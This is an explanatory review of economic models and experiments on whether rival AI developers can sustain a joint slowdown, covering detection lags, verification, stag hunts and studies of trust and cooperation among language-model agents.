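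In equilibrium neither developer has to use the option. Each could have forced joint restraint by giving up a small amount of payoff, so when one doesn't, the other can infer that it already expects restraint. The argument depends on this loss of payoff. Earlier models with free commitments kept the bad equilibrium, because nothing discouraged both players from committing to it at once. Dutta and Ishii point out that in other kinds of games the same option need not lead to a better outcome.

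Experimental evidence supports binding by degrees. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players of the minimum-effort game talk beforehand while gradually committing themselves to what they said. In theory, this too leaves only the efficient outcome. Subjects earned significantly more this way, and came closer to the efficient outcome, than with several kinds of non-binding talk. Commitment helped even though the minimum-effort game gives no one a motive to cheat.

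Dutta and Ishii's players see every option their partner gives up, and neither player can recover an option after giving it up. A developer that wanted to copy them would need to take a step that its partner could verify and that it could not reverse. It might cancel computing time reserved for the training run and let the partner confirm the cancellation with the supplier. The commitment would be weak if the developer could rent the same machines again the following week, and much stronger if the supplier had already promised them to someone else.

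## Mathematical models of AI developers who would slow down only together

An AI developer that slows down alone remains exposed to any disaster that a faster rival causes, a danger the laboratory games left out. Economists have built mathematical models of firms in this position. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described a similar position in January 2026, when both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. Economists use the models to work out which combinations of danger, profit and detection speed would let a joint slowdown hold among firms that behave as the models assume, but the models can't be used to determine how dangerous AI is.

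### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed. Either firm can stop at any time, but it can never restart. A firm keeps earning after it stops, and its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as at least one firm pushes the frontier forward, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives. At a hazard of 0.5, the chance of disaster in a hundredth of a time unit is about half a percent. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, as if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology that firms can reach only by advancing.

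If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier does not advance past the point where the hazard equals the proportional rate at which a firm could raise its profit by advancing alone. From that point on, a firm whose rival had stopped would want to stop too. A firm that reaches it knows that if it stops, its rival will too, so it has no reason to go further.

The ceiling can still be far too high for the firms themselves. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per unit of technology (α), its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25 (β), and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. By the paper's formulas, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, at a technology level of about 2.3. Under a binding agreement to stop together, they would choose a hazard of 0.25 and a level of about 0.6, because progress by both firms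 raises each one's profit at a rate of only α−β. Perfect visibility prevents an endless race here, but the firms still go about four times as far as they would under the agreement.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that receives the news learns that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until then, it can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. A firm that stops first falls further behind every day until its rival hears about the stop, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing.

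Racing forever is an equilibrium if the delay is long enough, but so is stopping together. In the paper's numerical example, α and β are as above, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium once the average delay reaches 15 time units. This threshold is surprisingly long, since two racing firms last only one time unit on average before disaster. Stopping can be worthwhile even when disaster will probably come before the news does, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race.

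If the average delay is shorter than 15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second and keep a small lead, so each may wait a while for the other to stop first. Under some further conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. A small imperfection in what firms can see therefore does only a little harm, whereas in Bagwell's game it could eliminate the value of moving first.

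### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

In their example, if both firms stop now, each gets a total payoff of 10 times its current rate of profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74, so stopping in vain costs it 0.44. With an average detection lag of 3.3 time units, the formulas give three zones of trust:

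- Below about 7 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 7 and 26 percent, rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever. Neither is willing to stop before the other.
- Above about 26 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two rational firms may still race forever, but there is an upper limit on the probability of this, and the limit falls as trust rises.

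These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race in this example. (The example breaks the paper's stated condition that the discount rate exceed α−β, but all the payoffs used here are finite anyway.)

Faster detection moves the boundaries in opposite directions. In this example, two firms have agreed to stop at the same moment, and each puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent (odds of 0.09). The table gives the value of each option, calculated from the paper's formulas.

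| Average detection lag | Stop at the agreed moment | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average lag is 3.3 time units, waiting for confirmation that the rival has stopped is slightly worse than stopping as agreed, because a firm that waits stays in danger for a long time. At 1.0, confirmation comes quickly enough that waiting is better. But the rival reasons the same way, so neither firm stops and no confirmation arrives. The agreement fails once the lag drops below about 2.3. At about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile even against a rival that waits for proof, because the rival gets that proof quickly. Between 0.56 and 2.3, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race forever.

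This second kind of stopping is less secure than the word "restored" suggests. The paper's upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is 90 percent at a lag of 0.5, and 30 percent even with instant news. That limit covers every equilibrium, however, and firms that have settled who stops first can do much better. Developers that learn about each other's stops slowly can therefore set a common date, while those that learn quickly and don't trust each other much should agree on the order in which they will stop.

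### Changing speed at any time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by the same two economists, lets each firm choose a speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time, so firms can pause, resume, or run at half speed as real developers can. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading system stays at or below the safety line, the level that safety research can handle. Above that line, a disaster can happen even while both firms are pausing. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means moving along the safety line at speed *g*.

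If the hazard is constant above the line, two cutoffs determine the outcome.

The lower cutoff is (1−*g*)(α−β), the amount by which both firms' profits grow faster when they race together than when they pace together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth the risk to both firms. Lasting joint pacing is then impossible, because a firm can always guarantee itself the value of a joint race by racing.

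The upper cutoff is (1−*g*)α, the extra growth a firm gets by speeding up alone while its rival keeps pacing. If the hazard is higher than that, speeding up alone isn't worthwhile even if the rival never reacts.

When the hazard rises with distance above the safety line, the model replaces it with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from that line the same value.

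Let α be 2, β be 1, the discount rate *r* be 3 and *g* be 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. To see what the freedom to revise adds, first suppose that each firm had to choose between racing and pacing once and for all. The paper's profit function gives these payoffs per unit of initial profit:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races | Resulting game |
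|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 | Both prefer a race |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

The same two firms play three different games depending on how dangerous the technology is. At a hazard of 1.2, the game is a stag hunt, and a firm would need to be about 72 percent sure that its rival would slow down before it slowed down itself.

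If the firms can change speed freely and see each other perfectly, pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing at 0.6, because each firm can answer a breakaway by racing too. At 1.2, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, at least among strategies that depend only on current positions. A firm can slow down briefly, have a period without risk, and speed up again, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on its rival's response.

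Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do next. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down so that its rival can catch up. The slowdown looks the same at first whether the rival is willing to pace or always races. If the rival is willing to pace, both stay safe from then on. If it always races, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

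Starting late can make pacing impossible. If two tied firms are already above the safety line, they have to pause and remain in danger until safety research catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the parameters above, the formulas imply that pausing is better for both firms than racing only if safety research catches up within about 0.12 time units.

Firms that cooperate don't always develop AI safely. The paper shows that, for some parameters, firms can earn more by taking turns developing at a risky speed than by pacing. They count a disaster only as lost profit, so a deal that suits both of them may still be bad for everyone else.

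### How long a head start can stay secret

The results so far hold only if each firm can see how capable its rival's systems are. But companies often use new models internally for some time before anyone outside knows about them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag *L* between building a system and deploying it. In its model, only deployment reveals the system, brings in profit and creates risk.

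A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1−*g*)*L* before its rival can react. When the rival does begin to race, it never closes that gap, since both are now moving at full speed. Let *B(L)* be the value of breaking away like this. If the hazard is constant at λ, and with the same parameters as before, the paper's formula reduces to

*B(L)* = (1 − *E*)/(1.5 + λ) + *E*/(2 + λ), where *E* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

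The first term is the value earned before the rival reacts, and the second is the value earned afterwards, including the lasting benefit of the lead. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the longest lag that still sustains it is the one at which *B(L)* equals 0.4. The figures below come from solving the formula for that lag and do not appear in the paper.

| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
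|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The tolerable disclosure lag rises steeply with the hazard. When the hazard is below 0.5, even instant disclosure wouldn't help, because the firms prefer a race. At 1.0 or above, secrecy gives a firm no reason to break away, because it wouldn't want to race even if nobody ever found out. Faster disclosure matters only between these values, where the paper suggests that an outside evaluator with access to internal systems could help by shortening the lag.

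Nobody has fitted the model to real firms, and these lags do not convert reliably into months. If firms discount future profit at 30 percent a year, then *r* = 3 makes one time unit ten years, and a lag of 0.09 is between ten and eleven months. But on the same scale, racing would raise a firm's profit by only about 22 percent a year if its rival stood still, which is very slow for an AI company. The numerical example shows only how strongly the acceptable delay depends on the danger.

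Faster safety research can partly substitute for faster disclosure. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.6, firms can then sustain pacing at any lag, whereas before the lag could be at most 0.09. A short lag never guarantees that firms will pace, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every positive lag when internal progress is hidden. The partners still need some way to reach the better equilibrium, in which they pace.

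### What revision changes, and what else differs

The two models seem to disagree about whether a binding stop is necessary. They differ in several ways at once, however.

| | Permanent stop | Adjustable speed |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the risk | Moving the frontier forward | Being above the safety line |
| Risk while everyone is paused | None | Continues above the line |
| What the rival learns late | That a firm has stopped | That a firm has sped up |
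| What restrains a firm | Its rival will follow its stop | Its rival will answer a breakaway |

When stopping is permanent, a firm that sees its rival stop knows that the rival won't restart. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling depends on this. If firms could restart, the threat of resuming might support a stop well below the ceiling, which would be good for both firms, but it might also support a race beyond it. In the adjustable-speed model, this kind of threat benefits both firms, which pace because each can start racing if the other does.

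The difference in risk matters just as much. In a variation on the permanent-stop model, the hazard persists after everyone has stopped, and its size depends on the highest level the technology has reached. Only a fast enough rise in the hazard can then end the race, whatever the hazard's level. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop anybody, because stopping wouldn't reduce it. Raising the hazard equally at every technology level would prolong the race, since firms already in great danger have little future left to protect. In the adjustable-speed model, a constant hazard does restrain firms, because they are safe at or below the line.

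It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference between the models' results to freedom to revise. But the models do imply different tasks for anyone checking an agreement. After a permanent stop, a partner needs convincing evidence of one completed act, while a pacing agreement requires continuing evidence that nobody has secretly accelerated, which is harder to supply.

### When knowing more makes the race riskier

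Information about a rival's conduct usually helps in these models, except in the middle range of detection lags in the permanent-stop model. Information about a rival's capabilities, however, can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that each choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and finds that the danger can increase when teams know one another's capabilities.

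A small example with the same features shows why. Two teams each have a skill level between 0 and 2, with all levels equally likely, and each chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its precaution level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its system is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 otherwise.

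| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about skill can take full precautions, because the skill gap is probably large enough that a little extra safety seldom decides the race. If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2, the leader can take only 0.2 of precaution without risking defeat, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If they know the lead is 1 or more, the leader takes full precautions and there is no danger. Full information therefore helps when it reveals a wide gap, but in this example the harm it does by revealing close races is greater on average.

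In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied rivals whose capabilities differ and are imperfectly known. In their model too, information makes the race safer only under some conditions.

These models are compatible with the case for monitoring a slowdown. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to another's restraint, and the information is about how strong a rival is. A firm in a pacing agreement needs to know instead whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed. In practice, an inspector who can see this will often also learn how close the rival is to a breakthrough. Partners would therefore do better with a check that shows whether each firm is complying and reveals as little as possible about its capability.

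### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

In the adjustable-speed model, the game changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the hazard rose. Researchers who argue about which game the AI race resembles often do so because they differ on some point other than the danger, which they agree is great.

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman base their stag hunt reading on these same assumptions. They argue that rivals would therefore have reason to attack the project or steal it before it was finished. Control would also be hardest during the sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage, and even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

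Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts a winner-takes-all prize and a catastrophe that would ruin both sides, but concludes that both will race to deploy first. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy gets a prize *V* and the other side gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each side loses 10. The expected payoffs are:

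- First to deploy: 0.5*V* − 5 − 1
- The other side: −5

The expected loss of 5 appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Being first is better whenever *V* is above 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 100 or a million. Deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where each side deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

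#### Is the rival's move still open?

The comparison above assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan states this assumption openly, describing the model as one of a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. Katzke and Futerman instead compare the race with an outcome in which nobody builds the system.

Adding this outcome to Tan's model with a value of 0 changes the result. Suppose the prize is 8 and, if both sides try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

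| One side's payoff | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −5 |
| Try to deploy | −2 | −3.5 |

This is a stag hunt, and waiting is worthwhile if the rival is at least 43 percent likely to wait. If the prize were 20, deploying alone would bring 4, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan summarises, likewise find that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the loss from misalignment exceeds the first-mover advantage.

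Much of this dispute is therefore about whether both sides can still stop and what each expects the other to do. If both can still stop, the shared catastrophe is a reason to stop. A side that is sure its rival will go ahead can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting. Tan's result is best read as describing what follows from that belief, and it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

#### Does each side think it is the safer one?

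A developer may race because it considers its rival careless. In the example, suppose it gives itself a 50 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival 40 percent. Letting the rival go first then adds 1 to its expected losses, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so it will want to be first even if the prize is worth almost nothing. This motive grows stronger the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

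If both developers think this way, at least one of them is wrong about the other. Credible evidence about a rival's safety practices could weaken the motive to race without slowing anyone down, or strengthen it if the rival turns out to be as careless as feared.

#### Are the two sides in the same position?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include both readings in one model of two states. They assume that a state that pauses is fully safe and that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They then vary how bad losing control would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, and how certain the technology is.

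Four situations result. If losing control is costly enough, both states pause whatever the other does. At somewhat lower costs, they are in a stag hunt. When the cost is low compared with the fear of losing, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In the fourth, the leading state would pause, but the one behind would race because it sees its rival's caution as a chance to overtake.

This last possibility makes it hard to give the race a single name. The leader could correctly conclude that it prefers mutual restraint but wrongly assume that its rival does too. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are currently limited but may be improving as concern about losing control grows. The boundaries between the four situations are rough, because the 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

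#### What each reading implies for verification

If AI developers are in a stag hunt, verification can provide most of what is needed by giving each side enough confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that states might need little verification once they recognise each other as rational. Fudenberg and Koh's trust zones only partly support this. A small probability that the rival is rational can be enough when the benefit of stopping together is large, but there is always some level of trust below which every equilibrium ends in disaster, however quickly information spreads.

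Inspections that show a state is complying may also threaten its security by exposing secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this risk to be manageable for superintelligence projects, which they think would be large and distinct from civilian AI. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a single choice, verification alone does not get the firms to slow down together. It does if they can keep adjusting their speed and the lag is short enough for the hazard, as in the table of lags above.

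In Tan's model of a race to deploy first, the effect of verification depends on the stage of the race. Early on, proof that a rival is years from success lets a developer take its time. Near the end, proof that the rival is about to succeed may push a developer that is behind to launch an unsafe system first. Tan therefore proposes combining verification with a guaranteed share of the prize for whoever comes second. With the numbers above, that share would have to be about 45 percent for each side to wait as long as the two would jointly want. It's hard to imagine rival states promising each other this much, and even harder to see who would enforce the promise.

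### Two firms, a known hazard and a motive of profit

All of the slowdown models discussed here have two players. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the ceiling extends to more firms if everyone sees every stop, because each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to follow. But a firm may need more confidence in each rival when it has more of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a lag of 3.3, a firm needed to be about 7 percent sure that its rival was rational. With four rivals and the same payoffs, it would need to be about 52 percent sure of each one if all four had to be rational.

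The firms in the model also know the hazard and know that they agree about it, unlike real developers. In the lag example, when the lag is 0.5, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 would keep pacing, while one that puts it at 0.6 would secretly break away. Detection therefore has to be fast enough to deter the less worried partner. A developer that wants to rely on a pacing agreement needs to know its partner's estimate of the danger, but a partner that hopes to benefit from others' caution has a reason to exaggerate that estimate.

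Firms cannot improve safety in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. In the adjustable-speed model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, although in practice leading AI developers do much of that research. A firm that moves faster might learn how to make its systems safer, or it might take researchers away from safety work, and either effect would shift the cutoffs.

In one respect, assuming that firms care only about profit probably makes pacing look harder than it is. Executives who also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else would hold back at lower levels of hazard. But wanting to win for its own sake, or distrusting a rival's safety work, would make pacing harder, and the models don't show which motive is stronger.

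Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that firms always receive accurate news about each other. In the permanent-stop model, a report that a firm has stopped is conclusive. In the adjustable-speed model, each firm eventually learns exactly what its rival built, and in the middle range of hazards it responds to any breach by racing from then on, so one false report of a breach would end the slowdown for good. Real partners would want time to question a report before acting, and that time counts towards the lag. At a hazard of 0.6, firms would have only 0.09 time units to detect a breach, check the evidence and decide what to do.

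## Experiments with AI agents as partners

Company directors may agree on a slowdown, but AI agents will probably do more and more of the work around it, such as reading a partner's reports or checking its code. According to *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), businesses are starting to use systems in which one model acts on another's output with little human review. Each agent has expectations from its training about what a message means and how closely to check a partner. Two developers could agree on every term of a joint plan and still deploy agents whose expectations don't match.

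An AI agent's expectations about its partner are easier to study than a company's. A researcher can give the same agent a reliable partner in one run and an unreliable one in the next, and wipe the agent's memory in between.

### Partners trained apart

Researchers have often trained cooperative game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can develop a private code that works because both sides know it. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues showed that such agents did badly with human partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method designed to address this problem, and its agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

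*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) tests Off-Belief Learning, a method that trains agents in levels. A first-level agent interprets its partner's past moves almost as if the partner had picked them at random, so it relies on little beyond their literal content. When five separately trained first-level agents played the card game Hanabi with one another, 6.5 percent of the cards they played were mistakes, compared with 6.3 percent when an agent played with a copy of itself.

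Agents can therefore work with unfamiliar partners if they share a training method that discourages private codes. Language models from competing companies don't share such a method. In GT-HarmBench, a test of how models handle risky strategic situations, Cobben and colleagues found that pairs of different models did 6 percentage points worse on average than models paired with themselves. The most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A cooperative model does well with its own copy, which also cooperates, but a different model may not cooperate in return.

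### Signals that rest on unstated conventions

In Hanabi, two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card that fits no stack, and the third such mistake ends the game.

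Every play has a probability of failing based on the literal content of the hints. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1, while the red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. Given the other cards in view, the card could be any of eight remaining copies, three of which could be played. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

Fukushima and colleagues define the convention gap as the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that failed. They prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player has no outside information, and the partner's choices convey only their literal content. A large positive gap suggests that players are also learning from which hint the partner chose, for instance by treating a hint about a card as a request to play it.

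| Who played the cards | Failure rate implied by literal content | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with the AI agent Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The first and last rows need careful interpretation. The human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes its own conventions, so they probably share more conventions than casual players do. The rule-based agents mostly played cards that were certain to fit, so almost no gap was possible.

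The three middle rows come from an experiment published in 2017, in which 228 people played with an AI agent drawn at random for each game. The Intentional agent chooses hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and the Full agent also interprets the person's hints that way. The Outer agent gives the person information they lack. Its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but people were worse at working out what to do with them. When people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, they failed 31 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for the other two.

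People sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to. In human pairs, these plays failed 22 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected from the literal content of the hints. With AI partners, they failed 84 percent of the time, compared with an expected 72 percent. People may have read meanings into the agents' hints that weren't there, though Fukushima and colleagues caution that the gap alone can't establish this. The estimate is also rough, because such plays were only 5 percent of the total and two people made more than half of all the human plays with AI partners.

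An average can hide this kind of mismatch. When a first-level Off-Belief agent played with a fifth-level one, which reads much more into a partner's moves, the first-level agent's overall gap was close to zero. But on cards no hint had pointed to, it failed 19.5 points more often than the literal content implied.

The developer and contractor who read the word "isolated" differently had a similar problem, but they could have asked each other what it meant, which the rules of Hanabi forbid. The experiment is evidence that agents can work from different readings of the same signal, but it doesn't show how often companies would do so when they can consult lawyers and talk to each other. The agents that produced these figures either followed fixed rules or learned only Hanabi, so their failure rates don't carry over to language models.

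### Paying to check a partner

Chen studied language models in an escape-room game. Four agents can leave the room once one of them submits the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one part. For the other parts, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it for itself
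- volunteer to submit the password

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest score nothing.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that set which games it would answer wrongly. The other agents were never told when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from a conflicting answer or a volunteer's death. Some models check a lot whoever the partner is, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. Checking less than this version did counts as trust.

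| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Same share, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
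| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini is uncertain because Chen reports it as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

After D made a single error in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at D. Chen describes the two Claude models as re-checking the whole team instead. That fits Opus, but Sonnet checked no more after the error than it did when D was always right. After D failed in the first two games, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at D.

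An error also reduced trust that had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet made 2.9 instead of 2.2.

Trust took longer to recover than to build at first, and the models aimed more of their checks at D when its two errors came close together. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24 percent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of timing for Opus, because a third of the games in the second average came before D's second error. If Opus behaved in those games as it did after a single error, the figure for the games after the second error would be about 43 percent.

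In the last three of the eleven games, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D if D had started well and failed in games 4 and 5 (39 percent) than if D had failed at the start (55 percent). GPT-5.1 aimed a larger share at D after the good start (92 percent) than after the bad one (82 percent). The samples are small, with ten runs for each pattern of errors and five for the partner that was always right.

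### Did the agents check the right partner at the right time?

The more capable models usually found the right partner eventually, but they timed their checks less well, because an agent that relies on a partner's record checks a reliable partner least just before its first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not check D as long as D had always been right, so it would have had no protection against D's first error. Chen's main figures count only games in which D was right, so they measure how long suspicion lasts, not how often a check caught an error.

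D also followed its script regardless of what the other agents did. A partner that behaved well to make the others less cautious would be a harder test, and probably a more relevant one for a joint plan between rivals. A partner's past behavior is useful evidence of its future behavior only if the partner isn't building up a good record to exploit later.

Heavy checking did reduce deaths from wrong passwords. In the runs where D made errors, Chen's figures imply that about 5 in 100 GPT-5.1 agents died from submitting a wrong password, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. But Flash kept checking and seldom acted, and 56 in 100 of its agents died because nobody volunteered, compared with about 11 in 100 for GPT-5.1.

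Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy where inaction is harmful. That is fair for AI teams with a deadline, but it is not a good argument against thorough inspections of AI companies, because somebody in the game dies every time the team hesitates. The partners in the hold-back agreement have promised to wait, so an inspection that takes another month may do them very little harm.

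### People and language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares language models with people in a two-company race. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then learn the other's choice. A company that plays Safe earns 1 if its rival also plays Safe and 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. A company that plays Unsafe earns 2.4 if its rival plays Safe and 2 if the rival also plays Unsafe. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

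The company that has advanced further wins 100, and tied companies split the prize. Only a winner then risks losing everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The expected payoffs of companies that never change their move follow from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
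|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 10 percent setting, both companies prefer a race. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between the two fixed policies is a stag hunt. A company should play Safe at 60 percent if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will, and at 90 percent if it is at least 3 percent sure. The full game gives companies less reason for restraint, because in a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent risk even at the highest setting.

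An evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts Unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices at the three risk levels. People didn't follow this pattern in Domingos and Han's experiment, which found no clear difference between the two higher risk levels.

The 341 people in the experiment played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People also differed far more from one another than runs of the same model did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven types, and people produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

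Models with similar overall rates could still respond to different things. Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk level. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next move for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it had little predictive value for GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. These are only correlations, but they matter for any agreement that relies on the threat of retaliation, as the economists' pacing model does. An agent that doesn't respond to its partner's last move poses no such threat, and showing it that its partner is holding back may not change what it does.

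Larger groups had no human players. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The payoffs changed with group size, so comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

Such races are not reliable forecasts of what AI companies will do, because the outcome depends on the model used. Under identical rules, an analyst who simulated the companies with GPT-5-nano would predict restraint, while one who used a Gemini model would predict a race. The human results are a better guide to how people behave, but the players had no shareholders, staff or government to answer to.

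### Stag hunts told as stories

GT-HarmBench contains 317 stag hunt stories about situations such as companies adopting safe practices. A model reads each story from one party's point of view and recommends an action, then does the same for the other party. Cobben and colleagues count a success when the two recommendations produce the best joint outcome.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
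|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 57% | 47% |

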